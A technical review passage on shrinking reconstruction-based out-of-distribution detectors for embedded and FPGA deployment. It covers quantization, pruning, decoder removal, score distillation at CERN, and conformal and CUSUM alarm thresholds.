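No published study seems to have compressed the decoder of a RUE or DRUE detector. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, combined quantization, pruning and distillation on a related detector, a VAE. They trained it with a decoder but discarded the decoder afterward, and scored inputs by how far the encoder's output lay from a standard normal distribution. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about compressing decoders.

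The detector ran on a miniature car's controller, a Jetson Nano, which is a small computer with a GPU and 2 GB of memory. Camera images in low and medium light were ID, and images in bright light were OOD. The uncompressed detector had an AUROC of 0.852. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 95.5% of OOD images and 25% of ID images as OOD.

Bansal and colleagues first tried each method separately. They made two smaller students by removing layers:

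| Network | Parameters | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 67.4 MB |
| Without one fully connected layer | 7 million | 26.7 MB |
| Without the encoder's last convolution and its counterpart in the decoder | 400,000 | 1.6 MB |

The student with 7 million parameters detected OOD images better than the one with 400,000. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the missing convolution had encoded information important for detection. So a fully connected layer can hold more than half of a network's parameters and still be less important than one convolution.

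Quantizing the original network to 8 bits made it about 3.7 times smaller. The speed depended on the kind of quantization:

| Quantization | Size | Memory for one run | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 18.3 MB | 90.6 MB | 90 ms |
| Static | 17.8 MB | 40.5 MB | 56 ms |
| During training | 17.8 MB | 40.5 MB | 57 ms |

Dynamic quantization gave the lowest loss of the three, but quantization-aware training gave the highest AUROC, higher even than the uncompressed network's. Bansal and colleagues also report a 38% cut in execution time with an AUROC only 1% below the baseline. The difference between dynamic and static quantization is also 38%, so the reported cut may not be relative to the unquantized network.

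With unstructured pruning, the loss stayed nearly constant until about 60% of the network was removed, but the AUROC dropped sharply after about 50%, so choosing the pruning level by the loss alone would have removed too much.

They then combined the methods on a second detector, which looks for unusual motion between video frames. Rain and snow, added artificially, served as the OOD data. The procedure was:

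1. Choose the number format that suits the chip: 16-bit floating-point numbers for the GPU and 8-bit integers for the main processor.
2. Set the least important half of the weights to zero, remove the layer with the largest share of zeros, and train the smaller network as a student. Repeat this as long as the AUROC stays above a set minimum.
3. Prune the last acceptable student, using a binary search to find the highest share of zeros that still meets the minimum.

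This cut the time per input by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU, with an AUROC within 5% of the original. The loss was a poor guide to the AUROC when the model was shrunk further. Removing layers from the 16-bit version raised the loss considerably, but the AUROC did not fall sharply until only one layer was left. Pruning also raised the loss without a sharp fall in AUROC at first, because it raised the scores of ID and OOD inputs alike. When about 90% of the weights were zero, the AUROC collapsed and the loss fell sharply, because an encoder with so few nonzero weights gives nearly every input the same output.

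The procedure needs OOD examples to measure the AUROC at every step. Bansal and colleagues point out that the OOD inputs a device later receives may not resemble those examples.

### Full and encoder-only detectors on an FPGA

In *Autoencoders on FPGAs for real-time, unsupervised new physics detection at 40 MHz*, Govorkova, Puljak and colleagues (2021) compared compressed detectors with and without a decoder. At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide 40 million times per second, and the first selection stage has about a microsecond to keep or discard each collision. The input describes up to 18 particles and jets, plus the missing energy, using three numbers for each.

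The dense network has 57 inputs, layers of 32 and 16 units, a bottleneck of 3 and a mirrored decoder, for a total of 4,768 weights, a fiftieth as many as the sound autoencoder. The convolutional network takes the same numbers arranged as a small image. The full version of each network is an ordinary autoencoder scored by reconstruction error. The encoder-only version is a VAE scored by its divergence term, so the chip needs neither a decoder nor a stored copy of the input for comparison. Govorkova and colleagues pruned half of the weights and quantized all four networks. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four simulated kinds of new particle.

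| Network | Average AUROC | Delay | Share of lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, full | 93.8% | 130 ns | 5% |
| Dense, encoder only | 90.3% | 80 ns | 3% |
| Convolutional, full | 93.5% | 1,480 ns | 47% |
| Convolutional, encoder only | 81.0% | 365 ns | 12% |

The full convolutional network was too slow and too large for the task. In the dense network, the decoder and the comparison added only 50 nanoseconds and used only another 2% of the chip's lookup tables, so a small decoder can be practical even under a very strict time limit.

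The full and encoder-only versions differ in training as well as in the decoder. A fairer comparison uses the VAEs before compression, because Govorkova and colleagues computed both scores on the same networks. Leaving out the decoder and using the divergence instead of reconstruction error lowered the average AUROC from 92.0% to 90.3% with the dense VAE, and from 91.5% to 81.5% with the convolutional VAE.

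Compression barely changed the AUROC of the four detectors, but it changed how many signals they detected at the false alarm rate required at the collider, one in 100,000. For a new particle that decays into four leptons (electrons, muons or their relatives), the dense encoder-only detector's AUROC stayed at 94%, but its detection rate fell from 5.3% to 3.4%. The detection rate of the full dense detector rose from 3.6% to 5.5%, with its AUROC unchanged at 96%.

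Quantization-aware training also gave unstable results for the encoder-only detectors. It adjusts the weights to reduce the VAE's training loss, while these detectors score inputs by the divergence alone. Govorkova and colleagues therefore quantized these detectors after training. Both approaches gave stable results for the full autoencoders, whose score is the error that training minimizes.

### Why reconstruction loss is a poor guide

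The training loss measures the average error on ID inputs, whereas AUROC depends on how far the errors on ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose both kinds of error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Decoder | Average ID error | Average OOD error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| Compressed | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| Enlarged | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

The compressed decoder detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as the original does, despite having the highest loss. The enlarged decoder has the lowest loss, but it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs too well, which makes them harder to detect.

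Experiments with different bottleneck widths also show that lower reconstruction loss does not always mean better detection. In *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025), which uses simulated particle collisions, latent spaces with more than four dimensions gave the lowest reconstruction error but not the best AUROC. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) reports that AUROC leveled off well below 200 bottleneck units, while the reconstruction of familiar data kept improving. Halving the default width of 200 caused no measurable loss of accuracy. A designer can therefore often shrink the network below the size that minimizes reconstruction loss.

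The AUROC isn't enough either, because it averages over all thresholds and a device uses only one. *Classical Hardware Acceleration of Quantum Autoencoders for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes quantization that left the AUROC largely unchanged, or even raised it, but disturbed the highest scores, which determine how much the detector finds at one false alarm in 100,000. It is therefore better to reset the threshold on ID data after each compression step, then measure the share of OOD inputs caught at a false alarm rate acceptable for the device, separately for near and far OOD data. If the score is meant to flag unreliable predictions, its correlation with the prediction error needs checking too.

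These measurements should use scores computed on the device itself, because rounding there can differ from rounding in a desktop simulation. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for inputs far from the training data that the decoder still rebuilds well. This search is worth repeating on the compressed decoder, because compression may change where those inputs lie.

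## Can the decoder be left out when the detector runs?

RUE needs its decoder for every input because its score is the reconstruction error. Other detectors use a decoder only in training. A VAE detector can compute its score from the encoder's output alone, or a small network can learn to predict the reconstruction error from the input. Both designs save memory and time, but the device no longer compares the input with a reconstruction.

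### Scoring the encoder's output

The KL score is the divergence term of a VAE's training loss, computed from the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j that the encoder outputs for each latent dimension j:

D_KL(x) = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

With one latent dimension and σ = 0.8, an input scores 0.17 if the encoder gives it a mean of 0.5, and 4.54 if the mean is 3. A VAE normally draws a random latent point before decoding. The device also skips this step, which is awkward on an FPGA. A simpler version of the score, Σ_j μ_j², needs no logarithm.

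An unfamiliar input that activates none of the learned features, such as a blank image, can get a score near zero. A familiar input with a lot of detail can get a high score, because encoding the detail requires moving the means away from 0 and the standard deviations away from 1.

Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) ran an early test on embedded hardware in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*. Their detector is designed to flag dangerous motion around a car, such as a vehicle cutting into the lane. Its input is optical flow, which maps how far each pixel has moved between video frames and leaves out most of the scenery. One encoder processes the horizontal motion and another the vertical, and the detector's score is the sum of their KL scores.

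On simulated streets, a detector that used optical flow and scored in the latent space had an AUROC of at least 0.980 for every kind of unusual motion. Two older single-image detectors reached at most 0.791 with reconstruction error and 0.810 with a latent score. These two results are close, so the gain probably came from using optical flow rather than from scoring in the latent space.

The choice of reference distribution also mattered. Feng and Easwaran's group replaced the KL score with a Wasserstein distance, which for each latent dimension is μ² + (σ − s)², where s is the reference spread. With the threshold set to catch 95% of simulated hazards, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 48% with the KL score to 67% with the Wasserstein distance and s = 1, and to 83% when they estimated s from the training data.

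They then ran the detectors on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer, with and without an Edge TPU, a USB accelerator that computes with 8-bit integers:

| Detector | Pi alone, 32-bit | Pi with Edge TPU, 8-bit | Size at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow, latent score | 149 ms | 58 ms | 2.4 MB |
| Single images, latent score | 231 ms | 21 ms | 3.7 MB |
| Single images, reconstruction error | 347 ms | 492 ms | 25.5 MB |

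The accelerator made the reconstruction detector slower because it could not run most of the decoder's layers. The Pi had to run them instead and wait for intermediate results to arrive over USB. This was a limit of the hardware and software of 2021, but before choosing an accelerator, it is still worth checking whether it supports every layer of the decoder.

The optical-flow detector took 58 milliseconds per frame, so it could process 17 frames per second. To reach that speed, Feng and colleagues had to use the motion between one pair of frames instead of six. On real street scenes with artificial rain, this lowered the share of correct alarms from 74% to 55%.

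### Back to reconstruction at CERN

How much leaving out the decoder worsens detection depends on the network. In tests by Govorkova and colleagues, AUROC fell by less than two points for a dense VAE and by ten for a convolutional one. Some detectors now running at CERN use the decoder, while others leave it out.

The CMS experiment uses a VAE called AXOL1TL in its trigger, the system that decides within microseconds which collisions to keep. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the version that ran in 2024 evaluated only the encoder. In 2025 CMS returned to squared reconstruction error with the fifth version. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that, at the same alarm rate, this version detects a larger share of most simulated signals than the fourth. CMS also added a new feature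 extractor, so the new score may not explain the whole gain. The ATLAS experiment kept only the encoder in the first stage of its anomaly detector, GELATO, because its chips have little room.

### Predicting the error with a small network

The second way to drop the decoder is score distillation. A large autoencoder, the teacher, computes the reconstruction error E(x) for each training input x. A small student network s then learns to predict E(x) from x, for example by minimizing |s(x) − E(x)|. The student doesn't produce an image, so it doesn't need the large output layers that make image decoders resource-intensive.

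A student for RUE would need the input itself, with or without the task network's features, because inputs with the same features can have different reconstruction errors.

CMS uses score distillation in CICADA, its other trigger detector. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025), in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, describe how it works:

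1. The input is a grid of 18 by 14 energy readings from the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures particle energies.
2. A convolutional autoencoder with about 300,000 parameters learns to rebuild grids from randomly selected collisions. Its error is the mean squared difference over the 252 readings.
3. A convolutional student with about 10,000 parameters learns to predict log(32 · error), rounded to the number format of the chip.
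4. The student's training data also include events known to have high errors, because ordinary collisions provide almost none.

The logarithm keeps a few very large errors from dominating the training. Errors of 0.5 and 50 become 2.8 and 7.4, so a hundredfold ratio becomes a difference of 4.6. Adding high-scoring events to the training data is called outlier exposure. These events need no labels, because the teacher can compute an error for any input.

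Vami reports that CICADA and AXOL1TL together selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. This shows that such detectors can process 40 million collisions per second, but CMS has not yet searched the selected collisions for new particles.

Gerlach and colleagues compared CICADA's existing student design with newer ones. High-granularity quantization learns a separate number of bits for each weight and removes the weights that get zero bits. A logic gate network consists of two-input logic gates and needs no multiplication at all. The table gives estimates made before the final layout of the chip:

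| Student | Delay | Multiplier units | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing design | 100 ns | 697 | 159,447 |
| Bits learned per weight, moderate compression | 69 ns | 1 | 38,111 |
| Bits learned per weight, adaptive compression | 50 ns | 0 | 24,947 |
| Dense logic gate network | 19 ns | 0 | 19,977 |

The 50-nanosecond student detected top quarks about as well as the existing design, and better at the low alarm rates that matter for the trigger. The teacher had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.85 on the two test signals. The dense logic gate network predicted the scores of ordinary collisions reasonably well but not those of top quarks. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few high-scoring examples. A convolutional version corrected this, but they had not yet converted it for the chip.

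The extra events used for outlier exposure were pairs of top quarks, like the two test signals, but decayed differently. The experiment therefore shows that students can recognize anomalies similar to the outliers they were shown, but it gives little evidence about other kinds of anomalies.

### Particle tracks in liquid argon

Chung, Cleeve and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers*, adapted CICADA's design to a neutrino detector. Charged particles leave tracks in liquid argon, which the detector records as large, mostly empty images. Chung and colleagues cut the images into segments. For each of three segment sizes, they trained a teacher and a student about 75 times smaller than the teacher. They counted segments with three or more tracks as anomalies.

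| Segment size | Student parameters | Correlation with teacher | Student AUROC | Share of the FPGA's multiplier units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 864 × 64 | 884,833 | 0.94 | 0.934 | Too large to convert |
| 64 × 32 | 32,865 | 0.51 | 0.854 | 218% |
| 18 × 16 | 4,705 | 0.42 | 0.499 | 43% |

The only student model that could fit on the chip performed at chance level, and even that one would have had to span more than one of the chip's four regions, which designers try to avoid. Chung and colleagues attribute its failure to the small segment size, because a segment that small rarely shows how several tracks relate. A better student would not help if the segment doesn't contain that information.

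One thread on an ordinary server processor took 64 to 76 milliseconds to process a full image, but the experiment needs an image processed every 3.2 milliseconds. About 20 to 24 parallel threads would keep up, which a single 12-core processor can just provide. The 75-fold reduction was therefore enough for a server but not for the intended chip.

The teacher's score also rises with the total brightness of a segment, because brighter pixels allow larger errors. But the student's score measured more than brightness, since dividing it by the total brightness left its AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.934 for the largest segments.

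### Cutting off the decoder or distilling it

*Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (June 2026) compares chopping and distillation on the same data. Chopping means keeping only the encoder and using a latent score. The distilled student models were trained only on ordinary collisions. Some learned to imitate the full VAE's reconstruction error, and others learned to imitate a latent score, which combines distillation with chopping.

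The first dataset contained jet images, with quark and gluon jets as ID data and jets from W bosons, Z bosons and top quarks as OOD data. The researchers trained 14 VAE architectures for each of three ways of scaling the pixels. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chopped models often detected more OOD jets than the full VAEs, although many had a lower AUROC and their results varied more. A score based only on the standard deviations σ_j worked very well with one scaling and very poorly with another, so latent scores need testing before use.

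Most students followed their teachers closely on these images. The smallest one sometimes did better than its teacher on all OOD jets combined, but the combined result hid large differences between jet types. Compared with the chopped VAE it imitated, it was much worse on W bosons, slightly worse on Z bosons and better on top quarks. A designer who tests only on a mixture of faults could miss such a weakness.

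The second dataset was the one Govorkova and colleagues had used, with four simulated new particles. The table gives the percentage of each particle detected at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. One type of student used boosted decision trees, which add the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no comparisons.

| Detector | Four leptons | Tau and neutrino | Leptoquark | Two taus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
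| Full VAE, reconstruction error | 3.7 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Trees imitating the reconstruction error | 2.5 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Encoder only, KL score | 1.5 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Small network imitating the KL score | 2.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Large network imitating the KL score | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Trees imitating the KL score | 1.1 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

Removing the decoder eliminated more than half of the detections for two of the four particles. Trees that approximated the full reconstruction error did better than the KL score on all four particles and better than the full VAE on three. Their lead on the two-tau particle was only 0.2 points, and the figures have an uncertainty of up to half a point. The exception was the four-lepton particle, where the AUROC was 0.937 for the full VAE, 0.887 for the trees and 0.838 for the KL score.

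The paper suggests that a small student can beat its teacher because it smooths the teacher's scores, but this benefit is hard to plan for. On the four-lepton particle, the small network had an AUROC of 0.847, the medium-sized one 0.645 and the large one 0.786. These are single training runs, so luck may explain part of the difference. A designer without OOD examples also could not tell which student to choose.

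The researchers did not train a neural student to imitate the reconstruction error on this dataset. They chose the KL score as the target because they found it best at low false alarm rates, but reconstruction error does better on three of the four particles in the table. A neural student trained to imitate reconstruction error might have done better than any network in the table.

On the chip, the small network took 5 nanoseconds and the trees took 10, and each used well under 1% of one chip region. The large network took 40 nanoseconds and used 18% of the region's lookup tables. The paper concludes that distillation often does slightly better than chopping but takes more tuning, and that chopping is still a reasonable choice because it is simple.

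### Scores beyond the training data

The main objection to score distillation is that the student learns from familiar inputs, which have low errors, but its score matters most on unfamiliar ones. The full detector computes the error for any input directly from that input and its reconstruction, while the student has only learned a function that matches this error on the training data.

Suppose the teacher's error is d² for an input that deviates by d from the usual pattern, and d lies between 0 and 1 in the training data. A ReLU student might approximate this curve with straight lines, the last one rising from 0.25 at d = 0.5 to 1 at d = 1. At d = 4, the teacher's error is 16 and the student's score is 5.5. The student's score is too low, but it is higher than every score on the training data, so the input is still flagged. Decision trees level off outside the training data, so they would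 score d = 4 about the same as d = 1.

A variable that never changed in training is more dangerous. If a sensor read 0 throughout training and then jumps to 10, a teacher that outputs 0 for it has a squared error of 100. The student's training data has no examples that link this sensor to the error, so its score could rise, fall or stay the same. A separate check that each reading lies within its normal range would catch this case with little computation.

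CICADA may have such a blind spot. *L1 Calorimeter Anomaly Detection Triggering Tests Using the CICADA Algorithm* reports that CICADA did not give higher scores to simulated "hot towers", calorimeter channels with a noisy signal. Either the teacher or the student could be the cause. Ignoring broken channels may suit physicists looking for new particles, but an engineer monitoring sensors would want the detector to flag them.

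Other detectors depend on students extrapolating badly. In the "uninformed students" method, which *Unified Anomaly Detection methods on Edge Device using Knowledge Distillation and Quantization* (2024) describes, several students learn to imitate a teacher's features on normal images, and a large disagreement with the teacher signals an anomaly. But *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022) reports that the disagreement sometimes vanishes on anomalies. A student therefore cannot be relied on either to match its teacher or to differ from it on inputs unlike its training data.

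### Making students more reliable

Outlier exposure gives the student examples with high scores to learn from. When real anomalies are unavailable, an unrelated dataset can replace them. *Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection* (2023) used handwritten digits as outliers for a teacher trained on pictures of clothing, and vice versa. On a device with sensors, simulated faults could be used instead, but the student would still have to extrapolate to faults unlike the simulated ones.

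Two studies from 2026 need no example anomalies because they make better use of rare familiar inputs. Both distill normalizing flows, invertible networks that compute an exact likelihood p(x), so they are only indirect evidence about reconstruction errors. In *Distilling Normalizing Flows for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, Tahseen, Clarke Hall and colleagues (2026) weight each training event in proportion to 1/√p(x), so an event 100 times less likely counts 10 times as much. On the four simulated particles from Govorkova and colleagues' dataset, the students' AUROC stayed within about one point of the teacher's. The delay was 5 nanoseconds for trees and 25 for a network.

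The students did worse at the strictest threshold. At one false alarm in 100,000, the teacher detected 1.5% of the four-lepton particles, the trees 1.1% and the network 0.58%. Tahseen and colleagues caution that such small percentages depend heavily on chance and training details.

Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, change the target instead. Their student predicts

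s(x) = −log₁₀(share of familiar events that the teacher scores at least as high)

An event in the top tenth gets a target of 1, and an event in the top thousandth gets a 3. This spreads out the rare high scores so that the student can learn the differences between them. The target also has a maximum, about 6.4 with 2.8 million training events, so the student doesn't have to predict ever larger numbers for extreme inputs.

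They also tested extrapolation directly by comparing the teacher and student on the four simulated particles that neither had seen. The student's average score followed the teacher's closely at every level, but individual scores varied more at the high end. The student has 7,937 parameters, 325 times fewer than the teacher, and its AUROC was within about 0.1 points of the teacher's on each particle. Versions of the student with 3 to 8 bits took 27 to 52 nanoseconds on an FPGA.

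This is the best evidence so far that a student can work without example anomalies, but the test was fairly mild. At a 1% false alarm rate, the teacher detected only 11% to 41% of the new particles. Most therefore scored within the range of ordinary collisions, where the student had plenty of training data. Inputs from a broken sensor or another environment could lie much further from the training data.

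Abson and colleagues also found that a student can detect far fewer anomalies at high score thresholds while its AUROC barely changes. When they compressed the student further by learning the number of bits for each weight, its AUROC on the four-lepton particle fell only from 90.7% to 89.4%, but its detection rate at one false alarm in 10,000 fell from 7.5% to 0.6%.

### Losing the error map

Without a decoder, the device also cannot produce an error map. A technician can learn from a latent score or a student model's output that something is wrong, but not where. The weighting in egRUE is also impossible because it requires the separate errors.

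Some of this information can be recovered. A student that scores one segment at a time, as in the liquid-argon study, at least shows which segment has a high score. A latent score can be split by dimension if the designer has given the dimensions a meaning. In Feng and colleagues' detector, the vertical encoder alone detected rain in real street scenes slightly better than both encoders together (AUROC 0.901 versus 0.877). The device can also store the decoder and run it only after an alarm, which saves time and energy on ordinary inputs but doesn't save storage.

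### Predicting the next layer

A microcontroller can also do without a decoder from the start. SNAP-UQ, introduced by Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, checks whether the activations of one layer of the task network are what the previous layer would lead it to expect. It works at two points in the network, one in the middle and one near the end:

1. Compress the activations of the previous layer to a short vector of 32 to 128 numbers.
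2. From this vector, predict a mean m_i and a standard deviation s_i for each of the d activations a_i in the next layer, using a small linear model.
3. Compute the average squared error in standard deviations, (1/d) Σ_i ((a_i − m_i) / s_i)².
4. Average the results from the two points, and convert the average to an uncertainty between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has two activations, 2.0 and 0.9. If the predictions are 1.5 ± 0.25 and 0.4 ± 0.5, the errors are 2 and 1 standard deviations, and the score is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5.

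The next layer's output is a fixed function of the previous layer's output, so a perfect predictor would have no error on any input. The score is useful only because the small model cannot copy the layer exactly and has learned to approximate its output on familiar inputs. An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck is limited in a similar way. Just as it can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well, the small model could predict the layer's output too well for some of them.

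Lamaakal and colleagues report that the predictors add a few tens of kilobytes and increase the arithmetic by less than 2%. The table shows the complete programs, including the task network, on two microcontrollers. The plain version uses softmax entropy as its uncertainty score.

| Task and device | Storage, SNAP-UQ | Storage, plain | Working memory, SNAP-UQ | Time, SNAP-UQ | Time, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
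| Speech commands, larger device | 182 KB | 220 KB | 70 KB | 52 ms | 60 ms |
| CIFAR-10, larger device | 292 KB | 280 KB | 120 KB | 83 ms | 95 ms |
| Speech commands, smaller device | 118 KB | 140 KB | 51 KB | 113 ms | 170 ms |
| CIFAR-10, smaller device | 158 KB | 180 KB | 85 KB | 178 ms | 260 ms |

Adding SNAP-UQ's parts to a network cannot make it faster. The plain version also stores some statistics, and the SNAP-UQ build combines operations more efficiently, so the table doesn't measure the predictors' overhead. It does show that the whole system fits on a device where two kinds of ensemble ran out of memory on CIFAR-10.

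With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, SNAP-UQ had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the plain score, 0.92 for an ensemble and 0.95 for G-ODIN, a method designed for OOD detection. Its AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones on clean and corrupted images was 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the plain score. The speech results are harder to trust because each of the seven competing methods has the same AUROC for detecting errors as for detecting OOD sounds, which suggests a mistake in the table.

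SNAP-UQ also detected falling accuracy sooner. On a stream of increasingly distorted handwritten digits, it flagged the drop after a median of 24 frames, compared with 42 for the plain score and 31 for an ensemble built from the network's early exits.

The predictors need no labels, but the conversion in step 4 does. Lamaakal and colleagues fit the conversion on a labeled mixture of clean and shifted data, so its results depend partly on having examples of the expected shifts. The conversion can also include the classifier's confidence. They did not compare SNAP-UQ with a reconstruction-based detector, so it is unknown how much better or worse it would detect shifted inputs on a device than a small decoder would.

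## How is the score turned into an alarm and tested?

A detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold should come from a calibration set of ID inputs that neither the task network nor the decoder saw in training. If the designer can accept false alarms on 5% of ID inputs, the simplest threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores.

Training scores are a poor substitute, because the decoder has practiced on those very inputs and rebuilds them a little too well. DataEval's *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for a software library, sets its thresholds at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The familiar inputs are the handwritten digits 0 to 7, and the OOD inputs are 8s and 9s:

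| Detector | False alarms on new ID digits | 8s and 9s detected |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| VAE | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Nearest neighbors on a classifier's features | 4.8% | 37.0% |

With 1,000 test digits, chance alone would move a 5% rate by about 0.7 points, so the autoencoder's excess is probably real. Detection rates are low partly because training made only three passes through the data.

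### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value is a more careful version of the percentile. For a new input with score s and a calibration set of n inputs,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most the accepted false alarm rate α. Suppose the nine calibration scores are 1 to 9. A new input that scores 8.5 has one calibration score above it, so p = 2/10 = 0.2. Even a score of 1,000 gets p = 0.1, so a detector with nine calibration inputs can never raise an alarm at α = 0.05. It needs at least 19 calibration inputs to do so, and at least 999 for α = 0.001.

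The guarantee holds because the score of a new input from the same source as the calibration inputs is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With n = 99, a p-value of 0.05 or less means the new score ranks in the top five of 100, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only raise p, so the false alarm rate is at most α for any score, even with a poor decoder.

This rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With a single set of 99 independent inputs, the true false alarm rate is typically about 2 percentage points above or below 5%, and with 999 inputs the typical deviation falls to 0.7 points. The rate is also an average over all kinds of ID input. If a tenth of the ID images show night scenes, a detector could flag half of those and no daytime images, and still meet the 5% limit.

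The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score drawn at random would satisfy it but would detect only 5% of OOD inputs. Also, p is not the probability that the input is familiar, because the calculation uses no information about how common OOD inputs are or what scores they get.

### When most alarms are false

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that makes 5,400 false alarms an hour. An average of one false alarm an hour requires a rate of 1 in 108,000, and a conformal p-value can be that low only with at least 107,999 calibration frames.

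The share of alarms that are real depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector catches 95% of them with 5% false alarms. Among 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 95 |
| ID | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about half if the detector still caught 95% of OOD inputs, but at the stricter threshold it would usually catch fewer.

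Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. They also note that an OOD input is not necessarily dangerous, so even a correct alarm may require no action.

### Combining successive frames

An unfamiliar scene usually lasts for many frames, while a false alarm may last for only one, so a detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for three alarms in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the camera would produce about 14 an hour instead of 5,400. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the reduction is smaller, and if all three frames were the same there would be no reduction.

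Correlated frames are a problem in the calibration set too. An hour of video contains 108,000 frames but perhaps only a few dozen different scenes, so it is a much poorer guide to the next drive than 108,000 separate photographs would be. Shuffling the frames before splitting them makes this worse, because near-copies of the training frames then end up in the calibration set. Assigning each drive or patient entirely to one set is safer.

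A martingale test converts each p-value to a factor εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and one of 0.81 gives 0.56. For familiar inputs, the p-values should be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the running product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

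Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, used this test with a VAE that monitors a car's camera. A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical equipment. Their detector draws several reconstructions of each frame, computes a p-value from each reconstruction's squared error, and combines the p-values into one product, which it averages over all values of ε.

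The p-values all come from the same image, so they are far from independent. Roughly one familiar image in ten might give p = 0.1 ten times. With ε = 0.5, the product would then be 1.58¹⁰, or about 98. If the p-values were independent, a product that large would occur at most about 1% of the time. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the dependence and treat the product as a useful signal without a guarantee. They also leave out the +1 in the p-value, so a score above every calibration score gives p = 0 and an infinite product.

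They then accumulate the evidence over time with a cumulative sum (CUSUM):

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ)

Here M_t is the product for frame t, and δ is an allowance that lowers the sum toward zero on ordinary frames. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit τ. In one reported setting, δ is 6 and τ is 156. Starting from zero, a single odd frame with log M = 30 raises the sum to 24. If the following frames have log M = 1, the sum is back at zero after five of them. Seven frames in a row with log M = 30 raise it to 168 and trigger the alarm.

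### Rain in an emergency braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector in a driving simulator, where a network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. The rain level in the training images ranged from 0 to 20 out of 100. In 92 of 200 test runs, the rain level rose above 20. In one of these runs, the distance error grew to almost 9 meters and the car crashed.

With ten reconstructions per frame and the settings above, the detector caught all 92 rainy runs and raised no false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was 18.7 frames, or 0.93 seconds, during which a car at the initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h travels about 25 meters. False alarms would have been common without the cumulative sum, because the products for ID and OOD frames overlapped by about 32%.

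These results are weaker than they look. Each run lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 runs cover about 13 minutes of driving, and zero false alarms in 13 minutes is compatible with a rate of 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for values of δ and τ that met their targets for delay and false alarms, and they describe no separate runs for this search.

A feature-space score did at least as well with less computation. Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network to map familiar images close to a fixed center and uses the distance from that center as the score. With a 20-frame window, it also made no errors, and its average delay was 13.3 frames. It took about 2.3 milliseconds per frame on a desktop GPU, compared with 31 milliseconds for ten VAE reconstructions. Twenty reconstructions took 65 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

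Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window length by measuring how long the SVDD scores stayed correlated, which was about nine frames. A longer window contains more independent evidence, but neighboring frames in it are still correlated. Using only every tenth frame would come closer to independence but would leave just two frames a second.

In a second simulation, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. The detector flagged all 105 attacks, 69 of which caused a crash. It was also right to flag the inputs in the other 36, although the car would not have crashed.

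### From RUE to prediction intervals

For forecasts, a range of plausible values can be more useful than an alarm. For example, a nurse can do more with a predicted heart rate of 160 to 164 than with an uncertainty score of 5. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (September 2025) turns RUE into intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

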